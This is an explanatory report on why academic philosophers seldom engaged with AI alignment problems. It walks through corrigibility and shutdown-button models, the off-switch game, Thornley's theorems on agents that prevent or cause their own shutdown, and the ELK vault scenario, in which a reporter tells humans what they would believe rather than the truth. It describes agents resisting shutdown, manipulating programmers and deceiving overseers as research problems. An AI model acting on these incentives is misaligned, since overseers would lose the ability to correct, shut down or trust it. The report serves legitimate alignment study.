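# Why informally posed alignment problems drew few academic philosophers and decision theorists

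## The question, the people and the competing explanations

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. A designer must give a system a goal or training signal, but this usually captures only part of what the designer wants, and a capable system may pursue it at the expense of the rest. A research field has grown up around this problem since about 2000, for most of that time largely outside universities. Its researchers stated some of their problems with definitions and theorems. One example is the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. They stated other problems in prose, often on internet forums, under names that mean little to a newcomer, such as "inner alignment", "eliciting latent knowledge" and "the sharp left turn".

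Much of this material borders on philosophy, since it deals with how a rational agent should choose and what it means for a system to know something or have a goal. Yet few academic philosophers or decision theorists (the philosophers and economists who study rules for rational choice) took part. The reason matters to anyone who wants their help, because rewriting the problems should bring some of them in if the wording kept them away, but may be wasted effort if something else did.

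### How the field grew up outside the universities

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a group blog and forum about reasoning and AI. According to the Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many of today's prominent alignment researchers credit his writings, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to enter the field.

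A few academics took up the subject early. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the thought experiment of the paperclip maximiser, an AI that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, in a 2003 paper. He directed the Future of Humanity Institute, part of Oxford's philosophy faculty, from 2005 until it closed in 2024. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for "human-compatible" AI at Berkeley in 2016.

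The philosopher David Chalmers made an early and well-documented attempt to interest his colleagues in the intelligence explosion, the idea that machines able to design better machines would soon far surpass humans. This idea is related to alignment but distinct from it. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, observed that academic philosophers had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion and that it had been discussed in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops. He guessed that its "highly speculative flavor" had put academics off. One listener at a talk of his complained instead that he would not define his terms. The published paper defines them and sets out the argument in numbered premises, so an opponent has to choose which one to deny.

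The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which published the paper, followed it with 26 commentaries. In his reply, Chalmers counted nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers among the contributors. So a well-known author, a journal and a numbered argument did produce a response, although the editors had solicited it. However, four of the seven outright sceptics never really engaged with the premises. Only three articles, by two AI researchers and an economist, dealt mainly with how to steer an intelligence explosion towards a good outcome, which is the part closest to alignment.

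In March 2015, MIRI (2015) launched the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum for alignment research. According to its opening post, *Welcome, new contributors!*, many of its early users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written for LessWrong. Its topics included decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims not yet proved or refuted). The moderators ruled general philosophy of mind and "non-technical philosophizing" off-topic. Work posted on a forum was therefore not necessarily informal. A philosopher who found the site in 2015 would have been expected to contribute mathematics, some of it in an established academic specialism.

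The AI Alignment Forum replaced it. The EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry dates the beta version to July 2018 and the full launch to 29 October that year. The LessWrong team built the new site and copied every post to LessWrong. By 2021 several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to the site's own *Welcome & FAQ!*. Its organisers had considered journals and conferences, but judged that immediate publication and open rating by readers would do more for a "pre-paradigmatic field", one without settled methods or standards.

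Only 50 to 100 members could post directly to the Alignment Forum. Working on alignment professionally was not enough to become a member, because several existing members first had to be excited about the newcomer's work. Everyone else could post on LessWrong and hope that a member promoted the piece or, from August 2021, submit it for a review that took up to three days. An academic with a result therefore had a way to get it onto the forum, but the surest way to become a full member was to build a record on LessWrong.

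*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), an analysis of the field's output, reports that researchers shared ideas across many media for speed, which made the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter. At least in later years, alignment work also appeared outside blogs. Another version of the same analysis, *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), found that the Alignment Forum and a preprint server together held a large portion of the published work.

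### Crisp statements, informal framings and engagement

A crisp problem statement specifies the objects involved, the conditions a solution must meet, and what would count as a solution or as a proof that none exists. An informal framing presents the problem through prose, analogy or a scenario and leaves at least one of these unspecified.

A problem can attract decision theorists without formal notation. Newcomb's problem is written in ordinary English and describes a player who must choose which boxes to take after a predictor has forecast the choice. It specifies the options and what each one pays. Decision theorists took it up soon after the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. They have disagreed about the answer ever since, but they agree that it should be one of the two options, backed by a general rule of choice.

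In this report, an academic outsider is a researcher who has a university post or training in philosophy, decision theory or a related field and does not already belong to the alignment community. Bostrom does not qualify because he helped build that community. Chalmers was a borderline case in 2010. He had come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997 and wrote his paper after being invited to the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit, but he worked and published as an academic philosopher of mind.

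Engagement includes knowing of a problem, criticising it, restating it, and contributing a result, and a person may do some of these without the others. Chalmers restated an argument, while most of his commentators either criticised it or developed ideas of their own. Someone who complains that philosophers ignored alignment may mean that philosophers never heard of it, or that they heard of it and proved nothing, and these failures have different remedies.

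### Eight explanations and what they predict

Three explanations concern how the field presented its problems. The first and simplest is that the problems lacked definitions, and a philosopher cannot contribute a result if nobody has said what would count as one. The second is that the community used its own vocabulary. Even when an idea is precise and familiar, a specialist who searches the literature using her own discipline's terms will not find it, and if she does come across it, she has to learn the community's terms before she can judge it. The third is that the problems were published on blogs. Academics find new problems largely through journals, conferences and each other's reference lists, so a problem that appears only on a forum may never reach them.

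The rival explanations would hold even if every forum post had been clear. Alignment may have looked disreputable. The AI professor David Krueger told Transformer that most academics wrote it off as "very fringe" until quite recently. Working on it may not have helped young philosophers' careers, since they need publications that a hiring committee will recognise. The machine learning may have taken too long to learn, or there may have been few philosophers with the right skills. The questions may also have been too hard, however they were worded.

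Each explanation leads to somewhat different expectations.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Missing definitions | A crisp restatement draws results from outsiders, even if it stays on a forum and keeps its jargon |
| Community vocabulary | Translation into a discipline's own terms draws outsiders, even if the problem becomes no more exact |
| Publication on blogs | An idea gains academic readers once it appears as a preprint or article, with its wording unchanged |
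| Fringe reputation | Engagement rises with the public standing of AI risk, for crisp and informal problems alike |
| Career incentives | Engagement follows jobs, grants and recognised journals, and people with secure posts come first |
| Cost of learning machine learning | Outsiders take up problems that need no machine learning and leave the others alone |
| Small pool | Few people take part, but they form a fair share of the relevant specialists |
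| Too hard in any wording | Outsiders read and criticise but prove little, and insiders also make little progress |

Venue should mainly affect whether outsiders know a problem exists. Vocabulary should affect that too, as well as whether their criticism addresses the actual problem. Missing definitions don't necessarily stop anyone from reading or criticising, and may even invite criticism, but they should make results scarce. A tally that combines awareness, reading, criticism and results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

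The barriers may also come in sequence. If a forum post becomes a preprint and no philosopher responds, the venue may have been irrelevant, or the preprint may have reached philosophers who could not follow its vocabulary. A failed attempt is therefore weak evidence against any single explanation. A successful one is more informative if only one thing changed, which is hard to arrange.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

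Exact statements of alignment problems came from academics more often than informal ones did. These academics wrote in the vocabulary of a discipline, published in its journals, and had colleagues who would read their work out of professional habit. If such a paper drew replies, its exact definitions may be the reason, but so may any of these other advantages.

The date a problem was posed is a further complication. The academic literature on value alignment began in earnest only around 2015, according to *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review that began with 128 papers from a search and added 44 from their bibliographies. A problem posted in 2010 had hardly any academic audience, however it was worded. By the 2020s the audience was much larger. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety research was a "super, super hot topic"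 in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. Any paper published during that rise had a good chance of finding more readers than its predecessors, whether or not it stated its problem precisely.

Researchers also tend to formalise the problems that can be defined precisely, and these may have been easier from the start. If so, comparing them with informal problems would overstate the effect of formal definitions, because part of the difference would come from difficulty.

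Some authors may also have stayed on the forums because they knew of no suitable place to send their work. *An Alignment Journal* describes a planned journal whose founders want to give priority to work that deserves a more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but does not suit a machine learning conference. The founders add that the current conference cycle is commonly said to serve foundational research poorly. Philosophy journals existed throughout, however, so the lack of a suitable venue can only be part of the explanation for problems about rational choice.

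The more useful cases break the usual pattern: a precisely stated problem that stayed on a website, an informally stated one that still drew outsiders, or an idea that appeared in two versions a short time apart.

### Whether academics were absent at all

Gavin Leech disputed the premise in 2020, arguing that academics in adjacent areas were already making a contribution to AI safety of at least the same order of magnitude as the dedicated community's. By that community he meant the organisations and independent researchers close to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks causes by how much good a given effort can do. He thought people missed the academic contribution because they counted only work labelled as AI safety.

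His estimate starts from the number of academic computer scientists working on AI, which he put at roughly 84,000 to 103,000. Call it N. Let C be the share of their work that goes into making AI more capable, and S the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making present systems reliable. Let CS be the fraction of capabilities work that doubles as short-term safety work, and SL the fraction of short-term safety work that carries over to the long-term problem. The relevant amount of academic work is then

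N × (C × CS × SL + S × SL).

Leech treated relevant work that wasn't aimed directly at advanced AI as 80% less effective than work that was. The total can still be large because so many people are involved. If only 1% of the work of 84,000 people were relevant, it would still equal the work of 168 full-time researchers after the discount. By one of Leech's counts, 94 people had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018, and he knew of 37 who worked on the subject full time.

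The estimate's weak point is SL, which multiplies both terms. If work on present systems does not carry over to far more capable ones, the estimate falls to zero however many academics there are, as Leech accepted. Critics thought even his 80% discount was too generous, arguing that people who are trying to do something else seldom solve the core problems. One critic estimated that the dedicated community did about 70% of all the work, weighted by value. Leech said he was highly confident only that the academic contribution was notable, and had low confidence in the particular figures.

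Leech's model covers technical AI research and leaves out philosophy, although he thought that work on decision theory or moral uncertainty could be just as relevant. It therefore gives no evidence that philosophers took part, but it does show how "resistance" could partly result from how contributions are counted. A decision theorist may prove something useful about artificial agents without having heard of alignment, and a search for philosophers who cite forum posts would miss her. The count also depends on where Leech drew the boundary of the dedicated community. He estimated that perhaps a third of its work took place at universities, and credited all of it to the community.

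More recent counts depend just as heavily on which work is counted as alignment research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, began with 102,329 papers from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. They used keyword lists and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies present harms such as bias. They classed 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics and 609 as mixed. Academia can look absent from alignment or heavily involved in it, depending partly on whether the 2,959 ethics papers are included. Roytburg and Miller describe two largely separate communities, with 83.1% of co-authorship ties joining authors from the same side, though by their keyword measure about half of the authors with two or more papers had a mixed record of safety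 and ethics work. They drew their papers from conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI's social effects, and left out preprints, so their 20,690 authors would not include a philosopher who answered an alignment problem only in a philosophy journal.

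## The shutdown problem: an exact statement and who answered it

The shutdown problem is a good test of whether missing definitions kept philosophers away. It had a small mathematical model from the start, written in terms of expected utility, which every decision theorist knows. If philosophers needed only definitions, some of them should have taken it up soon after it appeared. AI researchers did so within about two years, but philosophers took about nine.

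### Corrigibility and the 2015 model

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues presented the problem in *Corrigibility*, a paper for an AI conference workshop in January 2015. Three of the four authors worked at MIRI, and the fourth, Stuart Armstrong, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper calls an AI system "corrigible" if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. A rational agent would by default have reasons to resist correction, because an agent that maximises some quantity will usually achieve less of it if someone switches the agent off or changes its goal.

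A corrigible system would let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and would not deceive them. It would also repair or report broken safety measures, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it built. Soares and colleagues narrowed this to a single shutdown button. They wanted a small formal case of the larger problem, and did not expect anyone to install such a button.

Their agent maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. The programmers have written two such functions. One, which we can call N, describes the agent's normal task and may contain mistakes. The other, S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function that meets five requirements:

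1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing of the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause the pressing.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises N.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious way to combine the functions is to use N if no one presses the button and S if someone does. The difficulty is choosing how much utility S should assign to shutting down.

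Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. The agent can lower this probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9 by giving up 1 unit of the work's value. If shutting down is worth 2, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, but obstructing the programmers is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. If shutting down is worth 20, leaving the button alone is worth 15, but provoking the programmers into pressing it is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9. With these numbers, the agent leaves the button alone only if shutting down is worth between 7.75 and 10.25. The range narrows if the agent can manipulate the programmers by giving up less value.

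A payoff that starts out in this range may not stay there. If the agent wins a lottery, its normal work becomes more valuable and it gains a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore adapted a technique of Armstrong's called utility indifference, which adds a correction to S for each first action a:

correction(a) = E[N | button not pressed, a] − E[S | button pressed, a].

Here E[N | button not pressed, a] is the expected value of N if the agent does a and nobody presses the button. With the correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that this agent shuts down when someone presses the button and will not give up any of its normal work just to change the probability of pressing.

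They also proved that it fails in other ways. For example, if the agent is writing software to run heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it for whatever it loses under S. This breaks the fourth requirement.

The other failure involves a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so only watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which raises the expected value of N given an unpressed button to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement.

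Soares and colleagues noticed that this resembles a standard objection in decision theory. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about the world, and the philosopher David Lewis complained in 1981 that it encourages people to manage the news. Soares and colleagues suggested that reasoning about what an act would cause, rather than what it would indicate, might fix the problem, but they left the idea to future work. This left open a question in a debate that decision theorists had been having for decades.

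The 2015 paper's model and proofs were exact, but its requirements were in ordinary English, and the authors were not sure what corrigible behaviour should include. Their formal description of a manipulative act covered some harmless acts and missed some manipulative ones. They also saw a tension between the fourth and fifth requirements, since they had no rule for how much normal work an agent should sacrifice to keep its machines obedient. Someone who proposed a solution could check it against the model but might still disagree with the authors about whether it succeeded.

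### The off-switch game

Four Berkeley researchers, including Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Stuart Russell, proposed a different model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The agent in the 2015 version needs compensation when the button is pressed, whereas their robot treats the press as information. It tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what she wants, so it can learn something from her decision to switch it off.

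The robot moves first. It can carry out its planned action without waiting for the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the plan and waiting for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the human knows which case is true and never makes a mistake, she allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. Deferring to her is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best by leaving its off switch alone.

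Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Deferring beats the next best option by the expected benefit of the good cases or the expected harm of the bad ones, whichever is smaller. In the example these are 6 and 8, so deferring gains 6.

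Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

If e is below 3/7, or about 43%, this is better than switching off. Above that, the robot switches itself off, which is safe but useless.

A more confident robot can fail more dangerously because it may act without asking. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting immediately is worth 7, while deferring to a human who errs with probability e is worth 9 − 11e. If e is above 2/11, or about 18%, the robot does better by acting without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this and thought that not deferring was sometimes right. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. They also proved that a robot that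 is certain what the human wants will defer only to a human who never errs.

Other AI researchers continued the work. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) remodelled the game so that nature moves first and sets the value of the action. They pointed out a trade-off in the original result, since a robot that is too uncertain will keep asking permission and be too inefficient to help. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) gave formal definitions of corrigibility, which require an agent to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer.

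### Thornley's three theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, restated the problem for decision theorists in *The shutdown problem* (2024). He reduced the requirements to three: the agent shuts down when the button is pressed, does not interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He did not require the agent to repair the button or to accept changes to its own design, both of which are part of corrigibility.

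Soares and colleagues had assumed an agent that maximises expected utility. Thornley assumed less, so his results cover more agents. He listed simple conditions on an agent's preferences and proved what follows from them. The preferences are over "lotteries", which assign probabilities to "trajectories", sequences of states and actions that each represent roughly the whole life of an agent. For Thornley's purposes, a machine need only act as if it wants things, and he does not claim that it literally does.

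The First Theorem concerns a moment when the agent has three options. *Leave* means leaving the button alone, so humans keep full control of it. *Prevent* lowers the probability that someone presses the button, and *Cause* raises it. At this stage, Thornley assumes that interfering takes no resources and changes only this probability.

He proved that under six conditions, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome with the button unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome with the button pressed. One condition is Option Set Independence, which means that the agent's preference between two lotteries stays the same whatever other options it has. Another is Backward Induction, which requires the agent to think only one step ahead. It predicts what it would choose next after each available action, and uses these predictions to evaluate the actions now. The remaining conditions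 link a preference for an outcome to a preference for making that outcome more likely.

The First Theorem is a problem only if useful agents care whether anyone presses the button, and the Second Theorem makes it likely that they do. It assumes Option Set Independence and two standard conditions. Transitivity means that an agent that weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z also weakly prefers X to Z. Completeness means that for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other. Thornley proved that when such an agent has no preference between X and Y, any improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer that one.

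He illustrated this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one, and for a given length it prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. The agent can be neutral about at most 6 of them, since it can value each short life the same as at most one long life. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one life to the other, and so may have a reason to interfere with the button.

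The Third Theorem answers the objection that interfering takes time and energy the agent could spend on its task. It keeps the assumptions of Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and adds that the agent is indifferent between trajectories that match in the utility gained at every step and in the time of shutdown. Thornley proved that under these conditions a patient agent, meaning one that will accept less utility now for enough more later, will sometimes give up utility early on to prevent or cause the pressing of the button later. He also proved that the more patient the agent is, the more it is willing to give up.

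Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and is indifferent to an extra step in which it discovers nothing before shutting down. It will then give up the 50 facts to avoid shutting down at the second step. A designer could train a less patient agent, but agents that ignore the future are of little use.

Thornley treats each condition as one that a solution might violate. An agent that leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them, so for each condition a designer can ask whether we could train a useful agent to violate it and, if so, whether that would keep the agent from interfering with the button.

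| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Thornley's assessment of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two lotteries does not depend on its other options | Utility indifference does this and shows some promise, but has the faults found in 2015 |
| Backward Induction | It predicts its next choice and evaluates present actions accordingly | The agent would not think even one step ahead, so it would hardly be useful |
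| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It does not mind, for its own sake, whether it tried to influence the button | A natural candidate, but nobody could be confident that a trained aversion was general or strong enough |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between prospects it is indifferent between makes no difference to it | Perhaps trainable, but unlikely to help |
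| Transitivity | Its preferences chain together | Perhaps trainable, but unlikely to help |
| Better Chances | It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y | Sensible action under uncertainty seems to need this condition |
| Completeness | It can rank any two lotteries, or is exactly indifferent between them | The option he was exploring in other work |
| Patience | It accepts less now for enough more later | Promising, but an impatient agent is less useful |

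The entry on manipulation shows where decision theory stops helping. Developers could penalise an agent in training whenever it blocked the button, but it might still mislead them, threaten them or build a decoy button. They could penalise these too, and still not know whether the agent had learned to avoid manipulation in general or only the methods they had penalised. In a quick look at the list, Thornley found no condition for which the answer to both questions was clearly yes.

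### Which premises the philosophers changed

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, dropped the requirement that the agent not try to cause its own shutdown. They proposed an AI whose only final goal is to shut down, with obstacles that keep it from doing so until it has done useful work. For example, its developers might lock the shutdown button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes and offer access in return for completed tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut down, so the button would also serve as a tripwire for a dangerous ability.

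They argued that this goal is easier to specify than human flourishing, and that an AI that has shut down cannot go on using up resources to make sure it has succeeded. That is a familiar problem with other goals, such as making a thousand paperclips, because the AI might never be quite certain that it had achieved them.

Soares and colleagues had already rejected agents that want to be shut down, because such an agent might do something harmful to get people to press the shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson accept that such agents have this incentive but think it is manageable. If an AI started producing disturbing images to make its users turn it off, its designers could change the next version so that misbehaviour led only to a slow and unrewarding shutdown. They could try again because the failed AI would be off.

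This reply works only if the AI does little damage before it shuts down. Goldstein and Robinson think critics would have to show that nobody can design suitable obstacles, but are less confident about superintelligent systems. They also mention a reviewer's worry that an AI might regard all its copies as part of itself, and try to destroy the world to make sure every copy had stopped. Personal identity, an old subject in philosophy, therefore affects whether the design is safe.

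Thornley (2025) followed up his suggestion about Completeness in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, where he proposed training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent might prefer a long life with many paperclips to an equally long life with few, but it would have no preference between a long life and a short one, however many paperclips each contained. To show that incomplete preferences are possible, he gave the example of someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but prefers mint with chips to plain mint.

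In this paper, having no preference between two options means choosing between them at random. Thornley proved that this pattern, together with some further conditions, produces an agent that maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each length of life is. The agent acts roughly like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect their chance of dying at any moment. It would therefore not give anything up to change when it shuts down, even if its other goals were bad.

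Philosophers object that an agent with incomplete preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. An agent that has mint with chips might swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which it likes less than mint with chips. Thornley replied that the agent can avoid this by making a plan and sticking to it. Some decision theorists consider this irrational, since it lets past events affect present preferences. He answered that an engineer only needs such behavior to be possible. This is typical of what he calls constructive decision theory, which studies how we want artificial agents to behave and how to build them that way, rather than how a rational agent ought to behave.

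In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Sven Neth examined the off-switch game instead and questioned three assumptions behind its theorem: that the robot maximises expected utility, that it is certain to update its beliefs by the standard rule of probability (conditionalization), and that the human's answer reveals her actual preferences. The first two matter because I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an agent's decisions worse in expectation if the agent meets these and a few other conditions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had likened the value of deferring to the human to the value of information in Good's theorem.

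An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Some philosophers defend such decision rules, and developers might want cautious systems that follow them. An agent may also turn down free information if it gives any probability to updating its beliefs incorrectly. Neth argued that a realistic agent should allow for this possibility, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction.

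For the third assumption, Neth used an assistant called Rob that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob asks, but gains only half a unit. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob does better not to ask once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold in the earlier example was 43%, because that robot had much more to learn from the human.

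Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that human error can undermine deference, so this part of Neth's argument is not entirely new. The model was attractive because developers would not need to specify human preferences correctly for the robot to defer. Neth added that if humans sometimes give misleading answers, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about what they want, and these are presumably just as hard to get right.

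*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also allows for an imperfect human. It proves that when the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences. This uncertainty may not be enough, which is compatible with Neth's example.

### What the exact models leave out

These models describe agents with probabilities, payoffs and preferences. Developers build current AI systems by training large neural networks, not by writing a utility function into them. A reviewer of Neth's paper pointed out that nothing in the transformer, the standard design for language models, obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility. Neth acknowledged the worry and argued only that, even setting it aside, the off-switch result depends on implausibly strong assumptions. Soares and colleagues had been cautious too, expecting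 the eventual framework for corrigibility to look nothing like theirs.

So a philosopher could solve the exact problem without making progress on the practical one. Thornley models an agent after training has finished and assumes that it behaves as if it had beliefs and preferences. The model leaves out the process that produces those preferences, although much of the danger may come from that process.

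Thornley uses the theorems anyway because, within his framework, a developer cannot logically be more confident that an agent won't interfere with the button than she is that it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. This holds however the agent works internally, because the conditions concern only its behavior.

Strong assumptions also weaken Thornley's theorems less than they weaken the off-switch result. Neth describes a dilemma for anyone who wants to prove that an AI will be safe. Strong assumptions allow interesting proofs, but real systems may not satisfy them, and weak assumptions cover more systems but prove little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered a guarantee, so each doubtful assumption makes it weaker. Thornley was warning of a problem, so a doubtful assumption in his theorems is a possible way to avoid it.

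His argument applies only to systems with stable preferences. A system whose choices change with the wording of a request may have none, in which case we could not use the theorems to determine whether it resists shutdown. Thornley also expected philosophers to supply the conditions and machine learning engineers to then design the training. He and his co-authors have since tested a training method for his 2025 proposal. The method lowers an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. It worked well on simple agents, but these are much less complex than large language models.

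### Why it took nine years

Philosophers could have read *Corrigibility* from 18 October 2014, when MIRI announced its release in a blog post, *New paper* (2014). *Philosophical Studies*, a leading philosophy journal, accepted Goldstein and Robinson's paper in December 2023. It appeared on 6 June 2024, according to its university record, and Thornley's followed in the same journal 13 days later. Drafts existed earlier, so philosophers took up the problem somewhat before these articles appeared. The gap was about as long for the off-switch game, which was released in November 2016. Neth's reply, also in *Philosophical Studies*, came out in February 2025.

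Academics had worked on the problem in the meantime. Thornley lists twelve papers on it, beginning with *Corrigibility*. Eleven appeared at AI conferences and workshops or as preprints, and only Goldstein and Robinson's was in a philosophy journal. AI researchers responded to an exact statement released among them, which suggests that venue, or the professional interests that go with it, determined who replied. Vocabulary is a weaker explanation, since "corrigibility" was a new term but "expected utility" and "managing the news" were not.

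The delay counts against the idea that definitions alone would have brought philosophers in, but it does not show that definitions were useless. The 2015 paper only partly defined success, and a purely informal version might have drawn replies even later. Exactness also seems to have improved the replies. Neth identified the assumptions he rejected, Goldstein and Robinson named the requirement they gave up, and Thornley chose one condition from his own list. A clear statement does not guarantee replies this specific, as the responses to Chalmers showed.

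Most of these philosophers had ties to organisations concerned with AI risk. The published version of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* lists among Goldstein's affiliations the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. Its philosophy fellowship prompted Goldstein and Robinson's forum draft of the paper, although both held university posts and the article reports no funding. Thornley received funding from the Center for AI Safety, the Forethought Foundation and AI Alignment Awards, and he thanked Nate Soares, the first author of the 2015 paper, for feedback. Neth's ties seem looser. In his acknowledgements, he thanked audiences at the annual workshop of Russell's Berkeley centre, where he had discussed his criticism of a model Russell helped create.

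Goldstein, Robinson and Thornley had trained or worked as philosophers, but they were therefore not complete outsiders by the time they published. Institutional support may have drawn them to the problem, or they may have looked for support because the problem already interested them. We can't tell from the acknowledgements which came first. Thornley recommends the problem to his colleagues as important, interesting and suited to their skills, which was as true in 2015 as in 2024. The organisations and the public standing of AI risk changed much more over those years than the wording of the problem.

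## Eliciting latent knowledge: a precise scenario without a formal test of success

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answer. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" described the problem in far more detail than most informal problems receive, but did not define "knows". If missing definitions keep outsiders away, the original version should have attracted few, and its two more exact restatements, one experimental and one mathematical, should have attracted more.

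### The vault and the two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a very long report they released as a shared online document. Paul Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley earlier that year.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that holds a diamond. The vault has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for a human to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI is built around a "predictor", which takes the footage so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for plans whose predicted footage they would approve of.

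A plan may lead to good footage even though the diamond is missing, for example by replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage after such tampering seems to "know" about it, since otherwise it could not have made the forecast. But the people see only the footage. More cameras would help until the AI found a plan that made the footage from all of them look good.

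An obvious remedy is to train a second component, the "reporter", to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Developers would train it on cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answers honestly when people are unsure.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The "direct translator" finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that correspond to the human concept and reports what they contain. If the predictor keeps a record of what is at each point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is. The "human simulator" instead works out what a person would conclude from the plan and the predicted footage.

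| Situation | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Could be in the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it on camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfectly faked picture | No | Yes | No, since people would label it wrongly |

The two reporters differ only in the last case, so they do equally well in training, and developers cannot tell which one they have. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator does better, because it copies the mistakes.

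### A game between a builder and a breaker

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game. The "builder" proposes a training strategy, and the "breaker" describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder can object that the situation is impossible or change the strategy. The situation does not have to be likely, because the goal was a strategy that works however the predictor reasons.

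In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and she exploits the ninth. Observers may not think of that one, in which case a reporter that imitates them will give the wrong answer and be penalized. The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that imitates an observer thorough enough to check all hundred. This reporter does well in training but still misses an attack based on physics that no human understands.

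The builder then proposes using AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. The breaker answers that ordinary training may discover such facts with much less computation than any process humans can follow. The proposal then counts as a failure, because "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" seeks a solution that needs only a little more computation than training the original system.

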